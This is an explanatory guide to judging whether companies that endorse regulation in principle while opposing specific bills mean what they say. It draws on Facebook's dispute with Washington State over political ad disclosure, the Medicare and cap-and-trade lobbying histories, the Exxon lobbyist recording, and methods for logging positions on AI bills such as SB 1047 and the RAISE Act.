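# Endorsing regulation in principle while opposing each concrete bill: how to judge a company's record

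## What it means to support regulation but oppose the bill

Companies facing new rules often say publicly that government should regulate their industry, then oppose the specific bills that would do so. They say the bill is premature or badly drafted, or that another legislature should act instead. In the United States, companies have done this with consumer privacy bills since 2018 and with the AI safety bills of 2023 to 2026. Outside observers, such as legislative aides, journalists and investors, have to judge whether a company means what it says, which is hard because a sincere objector and a company trying to delay regulation can make the same arguments.

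Facebook's dispute with Washington State over political advertising predates the AI bills and is unusually well documented in lobbying letters, draft rules, a settlement, and a June 2026 court judgment.

### Facebook and Washington State

In a Washington Post op-ed published on 30 March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), asked for new rules in four areas (Zuckerberg 2019, *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*). On harmful content, he suggested that outside bodies set standards and measure companies against them. On elections, he wanted common standards for verifying political actors, and laws that cover divisive issues as well as candidates. On privacy, he wanted more countries to adopt rules like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with sanctions for companies that make mistakes. The fourth area was data portability, the ability of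 users to move their data between services. He preferred a common global framework to regulation that "varies significantly by country and state."

A 1972 Washington State law requires any business that sells political ads to let anyone who asks see who bought an ad and what it cost. In early 2018, state senator Guy Palumbo sponsored a bill to make explicit that the law covered internet advertising. The Internet Association, a trade association that lobbied in its own name and was funded by its members, including Facebook and Google, testified against the bill. According to The Stranger's *Tech Lobby Mobilizes Against Transparency Bill in Olympia* (2018), the association sent the Senate majority leader a letter in February asking to have the bill held in committee. In the same letter, it requested an amendment that would require advertisers to identify their own ads as political and allow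 platforms to rely in good faith on what advertisers told them. Palumbo replied that under such language he could buy a million dollars of attack ads without marking them as political, and the platform would have nothing to report.

Eli Sanders, who reported this story for the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, also filed complaints against Facebook with the state, so he was a party to the dispute he was covering.

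In letters of September 2018, Google and the Internet Association both professed support for election transparency, The Stranger reported, but the association called it "technologically impossible" for its members to know whether every ad was political. Staff at the state's regulator, the Washington Public Disclosure Commission, answered requests for changes to the proposed rules one by one in the *Summary of Public Comment on Proposed Permanent Rules 2018* (2018). They refused to let platforms rely on the advertiser's word, observing that some platforms ban political ads and so must be able to recognize them. They did agree to give sellers 24 hours to make the information available and to accept a cost estimate while the final price was unknown. The commission's *Minutes* (2018) show that the commissioners adopted the permanent rules 3-0 on 29 November, effective 1 January 2019.

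One of Facebook's lawyers went further than asking for changes, telling the commission in October 2018 that the company had "broad immunity" from the state's ad rules, as The Stranger's *Facebook Says It's Immune from Washington State Law* (2018) recounted. The lawyer cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. In December Facebook paid $200,000, plus $38,500 in costs and fees, to settle a suit that the Washington State Attorney General's Office had brought over earlier ads. It then announced that it would stop taking state and local political ads in Washington. Ads kept appearing, and Sanders asked for the records. On 12 March 2019 Facebook told the commission that it did not accept such ads, and that the law on companies selling them therefore did not apply to it. In the same letter, which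 The Stranger quoted, Facebook called itself "broadly committed to transparency in political advertising," 18 days before Zuckerberg's op-ed appeared.

Sanders concluded in The Stranger that Zuckerberg wanted new regulation of political ads, but not the regulation Washington State had enacted. Sanders acknowledged that a desire for common standards might explain part of the resistance, since a company that sells ads everywhere could face different rules in every state and city.

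Some evidence also favors Facebook. In April 2018 it backed a Maryland bill on online political ads, which one of its vice presidents told CBS News would be "a national model for the other 49 states to follow." PBS NewsHour's *Facebook moving ahead with ad regulation before scheduled congressional testimony next week* reported that Zuckerberg endorsed a federal bill by name that month, the Honest Ads Act. The bill would have made platforms keep public copies of political ads, with the buyer, price and targeting of each. The endorsement came late. Only weeks earlier, Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's battle to kill the Honest Ads Act* had reported Zuckerberg speaking well of most of the bill but doubting that it would pass.

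### How people received the op-ed

Democrats in Congress were divided over Zuckerberg's call for regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal posted "Zuckerberg is right" and said it was time for Congress to set clear rules. Senator Mark Warner urged the company to work with Congress and said the largest platforms would need a higher level of regulation. Representative David Cicilline asked whether anyone even wanted Zuckerberg's advice. The Washington Examiner's *Congress to Zuckerberg* (2019) reported these responses along with that of Brendan Carr, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, who thought that letting government make decisions about speech would violate the First Amendment.

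Advocacy groups mostly responded to Zuckerberg's op-ed by pointing to Facebook's behavior. Privacy International's *Are you serious Mr Zuckerberg?* advised the company to start by complying with existing strong laws and to stop opposing a further European privacy regulation then under debate. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said the real proof would be "what the company does on the Hill tomorrow." Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg's Calls for Regulation Are Seen Missing the Mark*, which quoted Chester, noted that Zuckerberg had not directly addressed whether a federal law would override California's. This was the most contentious question in the privacy debate, and associations that included Facebook were lobbying on it. Britain's information commissioner said that, in light of the op-ed, she expected Facebook to review its appeal against a £500,000 fine for data protection violations.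 In May, a Canadian member of Parliament remarked that Zuckerberg was not in the witness chair, though he had said he looked forward to discussing these issues with lawmakers around the world (openparliament.ca, 2019).

### What became of the Washington dispute

Washington's attorney general sued again in April 2020. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta did not dispute that its answers to 12 requests for records had broken the disclosure law, but argued that the law violated its right to free speech and that the penalty was unlawful. The trial court had counted 822 violations, found them intentional and tripled the amounts, for a total of about $35.2 million including legal costs. On 18 June 2026, six of the nine justices upheld Meta's liability. The penalty stood because there was no majority to either affirm or reverse it.

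Meta's objection has more merit than the penalty might suggest. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta asks the US Supreme Court to take the case and argues that Washington's demands make political ads there financially irrational to carry. A platform must produce detailed records within two business days for anyone who asks, yet only three people asked Meta between 2018 and 2021. Three of the Washington justices would have sent the free speech claim back to the trial court for fact-finding. Meta also relies on *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with newspapers that had challenged a Maryland disclosure law Facebook had recommended to the other 49 states. A Washington judge has paused the order that Meta comply in full, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

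In support of the state's position, the details missing from Meta's public ad archive can matter. The archive gives spending only as a range. In 2018 a Seattle campaign reported spending $1,250 on Facebook ads and the same amount on Twitter ads. After Twitter disclosed that the campaign had spent nothing on its ads, the campaign corrected its Facebook figure to $374.81.

### The pattern and its parts

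An endorsement in principle is a public statement that government should regulate an activity, without support for any particular bill. A company fits the pattern when it makes such endorsements but repeatedly opposes the bills that would carry them out. Opposing a single bill is not enough to establish the pattern.

Endorsements differ in how much they commit a company to. The weakest endorse only a value, such as the "transparency" in Facebook's letter of March 2019, which almost any rule, or none, could satisfy. A list of principles is firmer. Most of Zuckerberg's op-ed is at this level, such as its call for a law like the GDPR, with sanctions. A company can also endorse a specific provision, as Google did in 2018 when it told the Washington regulator that it would accept disclosure of the gender, age range and location an advertiser was targeting. The strongest form is support for a bill's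 text, as with the Honest Ads Act. The more specific the endorsement, the easier it is to check against the next bill. But a company risks little by supporting even a bill's text if it expects the bill to fail.

Opposition also varies in degree, which the word "opposed" in a news story doesn't show. A company can give its reasons in testimony or letters, or request an amendment to fix a specific fault. It can also ask a committee to hold the bill so that it dies without a vote, or ask a governor or president to veto it after the legislature has passed it. In its 2018 letter, the Internet Association asked for both an amendment and a hold, so a reader who saw only one of those requests would overestimate or underestimate its opposition. Companies can also let associations oppose a bill for them. The regulator's summary of industry requests lists Google, the Internet Association and a second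 association, TechNet, but not Facebook. Some companies spend money on elections to help friendly legislators or defeat hostile ones. Companies can also continue their opposition after a bill becomes law by suing, complying slowly, leaving the market or claiming that the law does not apply.

Three objections recur.

- **Too early.** The technology or the evidence is still unsettled, and a law written now would fix mistakes in place.
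- **Badly drafted.** The aim is right but the text is wrong. The Internet Association said this of Palumbo's bill, which in its view put a duty on platforms that only advertisers could fulfill.
- **Wrong legislature.** The subject needs one national or international rule, and separate laws produce a patchwork, the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must obey all at once.

A company's reasons for opposing a particular bill may be correct. Meyer (2019) granted in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* that uniform rules would save businesses much effort. But he pointed out that Europe lets people demand the removal of some information about themselves, which American free speech law would not permit. A single rule for both would require one side to give up a choice it had made deliberately.

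### How a bill becomes law, and where it can die

In most states a legislator introduces a bill in one of two chambers, and a committee that covers the subject decides whether to hear it. Bills that cost money often also need to go through a fiscal committee. In Washington a Rules Committee then chooses which bills reach the floor, which is why the Internet Association wrote to the majority leader about that committee. If the bill passes a floor vote, the other chamber repeats the process, and both must agree on the text. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto usually takes a supermajority. Many legislatures sit for only part of the year, so a bill can fail through delay alone.

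A federal bill follows a similar path through the House of Representatives and the Senate to the president, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate also takes 60 of 100 votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most federal bills never leave committee. The Honest Ads Act did not get a hearing in the spring of 2018, and the Benton Institute's *Congress roasted Facebook on TV, but won't hear any bills* noted that the opposition to it had not come from technology companies. A bill's failure is therefore weak evidence about any one company. A company's record depends on what it did at the points where it could have helped or hindered the bill.

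After a bill passes, an agency often still has to write detailed rules, as Washington's commission did, and courts can strike down or narrow both the statute and the rules.

### Preemption, ceilings and floors

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can state the preemption expressly in a statute, or a court can find it implied because the two laws cannot operate together. Facebook argued that Section 230 preempted Washington State's law because Congress had already barred the state from imposing these duties on a platform. The state's Court of Appeals rejected that argument in 2024, and the company did not renew it before the state's Supreme Court.

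A federal law can preempt state law to different degrees. Suppose Congress required platforms to publish the price of each political ad as a range, while Washington State required the exact figure. If the federal law were a ceiling, it would bar stricter state rules, and Washington's requirement would no longer apply. If it were a floor, it would set only a minimum, and Washington could keep its requirement. Two companies can therefore both call for "a federal standard" while disagreeing about whether stricter state laws already on the books should stay in force.

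### Good faith as a matter of conduct

A company can consistently support regulation and oppose a particular bill, because wanting a law on a subject doesn't mean wanting every law proposed on it. Anyone who cares about the subject will find some bills worse than having no law. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, told Bloomberg that "there's good regulation and there's bad regulation," which is true of every industry. The endorsement becomes meaningless only if the company never finds a bill it considers good.

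From here on, a "good-faith objection" means one that the company would drop if the fault it names were fixed. This definition leaves motive aside because outsiders cannot see motives, a large company has many at once, and a self-interested objection may still identify a real defect. Each standard objection implies a fix. A bill that is "too early" needs time and evidence, a "badly drafted" bill needs an amendment, and a bill in the "wrong legislature" needs a comparable bill in the right one. Because conduct leaves a record, observers can check whether the company's opposition ended, softened or shifted to a different objection once the fix was made.

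Washington provides only partial evidence on this measure. The regulator granted some of what the industry had asked for, and Facebook still denied that the law covered it. But the regulator refused the largest request, permission to rely on the advertiser's word, so we don't know how the companies would have acted if they had received it. The Maryland endorsement is stronger evidence, because a company that recommends one state's ad law to the rest of the country does not object to state ad laws in principle. But if the Section 230 argument had succeeded in Washington, it seems it would have threatened Maryland's law too.

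## Why a company might do both

In April 2018 Facebook recommended Maryland's political ad law to the rest of the country, and in October it claimed immunity from a similar law in Washington. A company could have done both because it never wanted any law, because it wanted one particular kind of law, or because its executives and lawyers didn't coordinate. Economists and political scientists have studied these possibilities for decades, mostly in fights over health insurance and pollution. Their explanations help an observer because each leads to a different guess about what the company will do next.

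### The explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that the endorsement is only talk. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and commits the speaker to nothing. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) rejects both the view that such statements are never credible and the view that they generally lead to good outcomes. A statement reveals little if a speaker with the opposite aim would also make it. Companies that want regulation and companies that dread it both benefit if legislators think them cooperative, so a legislator learns almost nothing from "we support regulation." A company reveals more by naming a burdensome duty it would accept, because a company that dreaded the duty would be giving its opponents an argument. If an endorsement is meant to lower the pressure for a law, it can be expected to come when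 that pressure is high, stay vague, and get no help from the company's lobbyists.

A company might also make real concessions to avoid larger ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves voluntarily so that consumers won't go to the trouble of seeking a law. It found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals as membership in conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, rose. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, especially when every company in an industry joined.

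Both studies are about voluntary restraint, but the reasoning also seems to apply to a company that backs a weak law to prevent a strong one. Its support should grow as the strong law becomes more likely and fade once the threat has passed. De Bettignies and Robinson add that a company may lobby for poor rules and then profit from acting responsibly anyway. If so, a company's generous voluntary standards are not evidence that it wants those standards in law.

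Regulation can also hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, recounts the political scientist Peter Swenson's argument that large American employers had reason to shift the cost of pensions and other benefits to the state, because they were competing with smaller firms that didn't provide them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, see a similar risk in AI. They argue that the most capable models' high training costs and low running costs favor a few large producers, and they warn regulators about incumbents that use "strategic lobbying" to keep new firms out. A company with this motive would back expensive rules that it already meets and fight exemptions for small firms. It would also oppose a bill that covered only the largest developers, because the bill would burden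 the company and spare its rivals.

Some companies want a law, but not the one being proposed. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) cites a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), in which 95 percent of 25,000 employers favored automatic compensation for workplace accidents. Injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable, and most firms were eager for legislation to replace them. A company that wants a law in this way should support and lobby for a bill of the right design even when it doesn't face the threat of a worse one.

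Finally, the company may not have one view. Its chief executive speaks to investors and the public, its lobbyists work to prevent costs, and its trade association speaks for other members too. Chapin (2019), discussing Swenson's research on American health care, notes that trade associations often took stands against reform without strong support from their members. The split can also be deliberate. According to *Beyond Obamacare*, published in the left-wing magazine New Politics, the president of the health insurers' association pledged support for President Obama's reform, and the association then passed $86.2 million to the US Chamber of Commerce to lobby against it. Honest disagreement and a planned division of labor look alike at first. It should be possible to tell them apart once someone points out the contradiction, because executives who really disagree with their association can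 correct it in public or leave.

### The problem of preferences

Hacker and Pierson named the underlying difficulty the "problem of preferences." People in politics anticipate what others will do, so a business's public position may show the best result it thinks it can get, which can be far from the result it wants. Hacker and Pierson picture the possible policies as points on a line, with two actors who favor opposite ends. A legislature usually chooses between two neighboring points. Someone who observes only that choice learns which point an actor dislikes less, but not how far both are from the actor's ideal.

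Their answer was to work out what employers wanted before each fight began, and then to follow employers through several periods, a "moving picture" instead of a "snapshot." Before the Great Depression, state politicians feared that social laws would drive investment to other states, so employers could block most of what they disliked. By 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide received the pensions. Accident compensation laws spread quickly in the same years. Since employers were strong enough to stop these laws, their support is good evidence that they wanted them.

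The same employers later accepted Social Security, the federal pension system that Congress created in 1935, but that is much weaker evidence. As Hacker and Pierson point out, businesses may stop fighting a law because they can't repeal it or because they have since softened it. Some also change their minds, so a company that praises a law five years after opposing it may have been sincere both times.

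### An example with numbers

Suppose a law's strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10. Company A wants a law at 3. Company B wants 0 but publicly says it wants 3. Assume that bills differ only in strictness, that a company's loss is the distance between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets, and that there are no rules if every bill fails.

With no law, A loses 3, so it prefers any bill below 6 to no law and opposes bills at 7, 8 and 9. B opposes those bills too, so a long record of fighting strict bills doesn't show whether a company is like A or B. A would back a bill at 5, because it would lose 2 instead of 3, while B would oppose it.

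Suppose a bill at 8 has an even chance of passing, and someone offers a compromise that is sure to pass instead. B would lose 8 if the bill passed and 0 if it failed, an average of 4, so it accepts any compromise below 4. A would lose 5 if the bill passed and 3 if it failed, which also averages 4, but A measures its loss from 3, so it accepts any compromise below 7. Both companies will support a law at 3, and B's support will look like proof that it meant what it said. Only a compromise between 4 and 7 distinguishes them, because A accepts it and B refuses.

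The odds of the strict bill matter a great deal:

| Chance that the bill at 8 passes | B accepts a sure compromise below | A accepts a sure compromise below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (none) | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 7.8 |

If *p* is the chance that the strict bill passes, the range that separates the companies is 6 × (1 − *p*) wide. It shrinks to zero as passage becomes certain, because even a company that wants no law will then accept almost any milder bill. Support that a company gave while it could still safely oppose everything is therefore better evidence than support it gave at the last minute.

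This test can misjudge real companies in both directions. B can endorse a bill at 5 if it is confident that the bill will fail. A may oppose a bill at 5 that it would accept, hoping to bargain it down to 3. Swenson, whom Broockman quotes on this point, compares the tactic to buying a car, where there is no reason to show enthusiasm while the salesman might still cut the price. The weakest part of the test is probably its assumption that bills differ only in strictness. A company can sincerely reject a bill at exactly its preferred strictness because, for example, the bill relies on lawsuits and the company wanted a regulator.

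### Medicare before and after an election

The fight over Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans enacted in 1965, is close to a natural test of this reasoning. Its opponents had a good chance of stopping it until November 1964, when the Democrats won a landslide and nearly everyone in Washington came to expect some version to pass. Broockman searched the archives of the NAM and the US Chamber of Commerce, the two leading business lobbies, to compare what each had said before and after the election.

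In January 1964 the Chamber's Karl Schlotterbeck told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine." In September the NAM ordered its field staff to get businesses to press every House member to stand firm against Medicare. In late November, after the election, it told a meeting of corporate leaders that it could count on only two members of the responsible House committee to oppose Medicare. It urged its members to back a voluntary insurance plan by John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, so that if Medicare was inevitable, they could at least argue for separate financing. By May 1965 Schlotterbeck was telling the Senate that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital care, and that larger cash benefits were the best remedy.

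Broockman concludes that the associations had never wanted the program. Business conditions had not changed suddenly between 1964 and 1965, but the program's chance of passing had. A historian who read only the 1965 statements would have wrongly concluded that the associations wanted it. He notes that every theory predicts business would express some support after the election, so the statements from just before it are the ones that help to choose between theories.

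He also compared what one person told different audiences in the same months. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman and a friend of business, told a Lions Club in December 1964 that nobody disputed that the elderly needed adequate health benefits. In speeches to chambers of commerce, Mills avoided the subject of Medicare or distanced himself from it, even after he had helped pass it.

Supporting a weaker law proved risky for opponents of Medicare. In 1960 the American Medical Association (AMA) and business groups backed a small program of state aid for older people who were poor, hoping to head off demand for Medicare, but the demand kept growing. In 1965 the AMA and the Republicans attacked the administration's hospital plan as inadequate, and each offered an alternative. Representative Wilbur Mills, a Democrat, combined all three plans in one bill. John Byrnes, a Republican representative,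 struggled to argue against it because it contained his own ideas. An AMA official later complained of "spending several million dollars in advertising to expand the bill." Even an insincere endorsement can be useful to legislators, who can hold the company to it.

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, disputes the whole reading. He argues that many large corporations did support Medicare, and that scholars have too readily inferred businesses' opinions from the official positions of national associations. One disputed document is a February 1965 letter in which the NAM's supervisor of employee benefits told Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan. Broockman replies that all five points compare the plan with the administration's bill, not with having no program. Swenson answers that the supervisor was giving a personal opinion and did not speak for the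 NAM.

Broockman and Swenson also disagree about a poll that the NAM took in January 1965. Broockman cited it as evidence that the NAM's members were almost unanimously opposed to Medicare. In his rejoinder, *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange*, Swenson (2019) calls the NAM's report of the poll ambiguous because it listed 36 percent as opposed but gave no figure for those in favor.

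Broockman's evidence on the two associations is strong, mainly because the NAM recorded its change of tactics in its own minutes. It is much less informative about individual companies. Byrnes recalled hearing from a large company, probably General Motors, that "maybe we might come out better in the long run" under Medicare. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, Broockman (2019) asks what General Motors hoped to gain by telling Byrnes this. The question is fair, but it applies to any friendly statement, so an observer who always asks it will never conclude that a company is sincere.

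The Byrnes plan also shows that a single scale can describe a proposal poorly. The plan was voluntary, which made it look weaker than the administration's bill, but it covered doctors' visits and drugs, which the administration's bill did not. Swenson considers it the more liberal of the two in most respects.

Swenson says he could be confident about Swedish employers in his earlier research only because their confederation let him read its entire archive, including confidential minutes and a former chief executive's diaries. Nobody outside a company has that kind of access while a bill is pending.

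### Cap and trade

A similar argument arose over climate policy. In early 2007, the chief executives of major American corporations joined environmental groups to call for cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. According to *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US*, many people saw this as a major change in American business. Congress did not pass the legislation, and the Environmental Protection Agency later issued its own rules.

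In *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, Grumbach (2015) objects that scholars had assumed companies preferred a market-based law to no law, without investigating what the companies wanted or what tactics to expect from them. He examines polluting industries' support for cap and trade as a possible case of the problem of preferences. Swenson groups him with Broockman among scholars who discount business support as fear of a worse alternative.

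*A Snowball's Chance in Hell?*, published by Cambridge University Press, answers Grumbach with an economic argument. A carbon price makes coal more expensive relative to natural gas, so an oil company that also sells gas could take some of coal's market. If so, the company has a reason to want a carbon price even when no stricter law is likely. But this shows only that a company could profit, and an observer would still have to check whether it lobbied for a carbon price when one had a chance of passing.

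European experience is a reason not to read too much into a change of position. *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018) argues that business support for the European Union's emissions trading system may rise at first and give way to opposition as the system gets stricter. Company A would follow the same pattern if a law moved from 3 to 7, without any change in what it wanted. ISEP, a research group on energy policy, used an opinion survey of carbon market participants as evidence of companies' views. Respondents have less reason to misrepresent their views in a survey than in testimony to a legislature, though they may still expect the results to reach policymakers.

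### The Exxon recording

Lobbyists almost never say outright that a company's endorsement of regulation is a tactic. Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for ExxonMobil, came close in May 2021. Reporters from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as recruitment consultants and recorded him on a video call. Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast parts of the recording on 30 June.

Exxon had long said that it supported a carbon tax. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* quotes McCoy as saying that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans and that, speaking cynically, the company kind of knew it, "but it gives us a talking point." Supporting the tax gave the company an answer when people asked what it was for. He called the position "an effective advocacy tool" and agreed when the reporter asked whether the company had calculated that the tax would never happen. Channel 4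 also reported that he regarded trade bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute as "whipping boys" that spared the company scrutiny in Congress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2021).

Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologized for the lobbyists' remarks and said they in no way represented the company's position, and McCoy said much the same in his own statement, Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reported. In *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*, Woods called the comments "disturbing and inaccurate" and a carbon price "essential" to reaching net zero emissions. He argued that a carbon price was preferable because Americans already pay to cut carbon through a mix of regulations and incentives, and most don't know what it costs. A company spokesman told Unearthed that the people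 on the recordings had not helped to develop the company's policy positions. But McCoy had been a senior lobbyist for the company since 2014, the Democrats who led the House Oversight Committee (2021) noted. The Climate Leadership Council, a group promoting a national carbon price that Exxon had helped to found in 2017, suspended the company's membership, Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group* reported.

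The recording has limits as evidence. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) complained that the videos seemed heavily edited and that Unearthed had not published the full interview or a transcript. McCoy thought he was talking to recruiters, so he had a reason to sound shrewd. Some of what he said also fits a sincere preference for the tax. When the reporter suggested that backing it made it easier to oppose harsher rules while still being for something, McCoy nodded, but he answered that without a large bill the government would impose one small restriction after another, a "death by 1,000 cuts." A company that feared this might well prefer a single tax. He also described the tax as a way of telling members of Congress to "put up or shut up." The recording is good evidence that a senior lobbyist expected the endorsement to cost nothing, but it can't show what Exxon would have done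 if Congress had been about to pass the tax.

Exxon's public record offers more evidence on that question, and Broockman's method of comparing positions over time can be applied to it. According to Unearthed, Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, just before Barack Obama took office, as an alternative to the stricter cap-and-trade system that Obama planned. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today." If a company backs a milder law to avert a stricter one, one would expect its support to appear when the stricter law is a threat and weaken when the threat is gone.

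The later record fits that explanation less well. Exxon helped found the Climate Leadership Council during the Trump administration, when its lobbyists were winning permits and a lower corporate tax rate and had little reason to fear a strict climate law. It was still calling for a carbon price in December 2021 (S&P Global, 2021), months after the recording embarrassed it. Those endorsements could be sincere, but they carried little risk, because Congress never came close to passing a carbon tax in those years and Exxon never had to choose between supporting one and stopping it.

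## Collecting what the company said and did, and what others did for it

Legislatures have considered many AI bills, so an observer can compare what an AI company endorsed with what it did when a law could have passed, which nobody could do for Exxon. A fair comparison needs a complete list of bills and a record of the company's conduct on each, including what associations and political committees did on its behalf.

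### Start with the bills

Before looking up any company's position, the researcher chooses a subject, a set of legislatures and a period, then lists every bill that fits, including those that never got a hearing. LegiScan tracks American state bills and their histories, and the National Conference of State Legislatures tags many of them by topic. Each version of a bill needs its own entry, because a company may oppose one version and accept a later one.

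Listing bills from famous fights is quicker, but it biases the result in a direction nobody can tell in advance. Reporters rarely cover a bill that a company supported without fuss, which makes companies look more hostile to regulation than they are. Reporters also miss bills that a committee chair dropped after a private conversation with the company, which makes companies look less hostile.

Complete records can show that support for bills is common even where the news is mostly about opposition. In Wisconsin, where lobbying groups must report which side they took, *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) collected 34,179 positions in support of bills and 17,327 against. These figures cover every kind of interest group and subject, so they are not a benchmark for AI companies.

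Birhane, Angius and colleagues deliberately worked from news articles in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of industry influence in coverage of large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This is a reasonable way to catalog tactics, but not to estimate how often a company uses them.

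Shelved bills can be informative. In California, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal sponsored a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. According to Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*, the state Senate cut the fines to $250,000 and made the law harder to trigger, and Lowenthal shelved the bill in the last hours of the session because he thought it had become too weak. A list of enacted laws and vetoes would leave out both the bill and the tech groups' letter warning that companies might have to stop serving users under 17.

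### What to log

A useful record lists, for each version of each bill, the date, the company's exact words, its position, the changes it asked for and the channel it used. The date matters because support is worth less once a law is almost certain to pass. People also tell different audiences different things, as Wilbur Mills did over Medicare, so the record should include the channel.

The record should state a company's position more precisely than "for" or "against." On SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, Google registered as "oppose unless amended," Meta registered "concerns" and Anthropic registered as "support if amended." A yes-or-no column would omit the conditions, which an observer needs to check whether a company softened its position once it got the changes it asked for.

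If no position turns up, the entry should read "none found," not "neutral." General endorsements of regulation belong on a separate dated list, so that five speeches supporting regulation aren't counted as offsetting one letter asking for a veto. It also helps to have a second person classify a sample of the entries without seeing the first person's answers, because one reader may take "we support the goals of this bill" as support and another may take it as opposition.

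### What public records show and leave out

Federal lobbying reports are the most familiar source, but they lack the most important fact, which is whether a company supported or opposed a bill. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report the issues they worked on, and they increasingly name individual bills. But as Hall and colleagues point out, neither that law nor most state equivalents require them to disclose their position. Companies on opposite sides of a bill can therefore file identical reports.

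Such filings still show when a company lobbied and how much effort it made, though an observer has to find out elsewhere what it wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) used New York's filings to show that Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on measures such as the RAISE Act, a bill on AI safety.

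Some states do record positions. The CHORUS dataset contains about 13 million of them from 17 state legislatures between 1997 and 2022. Brown University's Climate and Development Lab runs a public search tool for the dataset, according to *New website allows users to track lobbying influence across 17 states* (2024), from the university's environmental institute. In eight of the states, lobbyists report their own positions. In eleven, including two of those eight, the positions come from testimony, usually as committee staff recorded them.

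Opposition outnumbers support in testimony, while the two are closer to even in lobbying reports. Hall and colleagues suggest that some groups find it politically easier to support a bill in private than in public. Neutral positions are much more common in lobbying reports than in testimony. A neutral group may be negotiating over the wording or hiding its real view.

CHORUS has three drawbacks for a study of AI companies. Its data end before the AI safety bills, and they omit California and New York, where the best-known of those bills were introduced. Its numerical scale also counts "support with amendments" as plain support, so anyone who needs to know the conditions a company attached to its support has to return to the original records.

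In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing. The analysis usually lists the registered supporters and opponents and summarizes their arguments. It shows only where they stood as of that hearing, and a company can change its position after a later amendment. Letters to the governor come later and often contain a company's most specific objections to the final text. A veto message explains the governor's reasons, which may differ from the company's even if the company also wanted a veto.

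The European Union keeps a Transparency Register of organizations that lobby its institutions. Researchers can use it to count meetings with senior officials of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Transparency International EU's *Pipelines of Power* (2024) began with the world's ten largest oil and gas companies but had to drop three that had not registered and so had no recorded meetings. An unregistered company may still have influenced policy through an association. GRI, which sets standards for corporate reporting, notes that official lobbying data cover only some channels and a few countries.

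Written responses to government consultations are better evidence of what a company wants because they are signed, dated and specific, but companies write them knowing that the public will read them. Leaks and documents released under freedom of information laws come closer to what companies say in private. However, someone chose which documents to request or publish, as with the Exxon recording.

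A legislator's own files may hold the best evidence. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew (*Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, 2025) that he sent his first draft to "all of the major developers" in August 2024. He asked for another round of edits on a second draft that December, three months before he published the bill. Those edits would show what each company wanted before it had a public position to defend. No lobbying register contains them, so a journalist would have to ask Bores or the companies.

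### Scoring a record: the climate model

InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, has done this kind of work on climate policy since 2015. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a system covering about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. Researchers collect public evidence such as consultation responses, executives' speeches, financial filings and news reports, and archive a copy of each item. They score each item from −2 (opposes the policy) to +2 (strongly supports it). A company gets −1 if it says it supports a policy but attaches conditions that would seriously weaken that policy.

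The items go into a grid, with policy questions down the side and types of source across the top. Positions on specific policies count for more than general statements, and consultation responses and statements by senior management count for more than other sources. To see why the weights matter, suppose that a company earns +2 for saying that government should regulate emissions and −2 for opposing an actual rule. A simple average is 0, which looks neutral. If the position on the rule counts three times as much, the average is (2 − 6) ÷ 4, or −1. (Those weights are invented for the example.)

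InfluenceMap scores how active a company is separately from what it supports. It gives no position score to companies that do very little, so a silent company isn't mistaken for a moderate one. Companies can also comment on their scores at any time.

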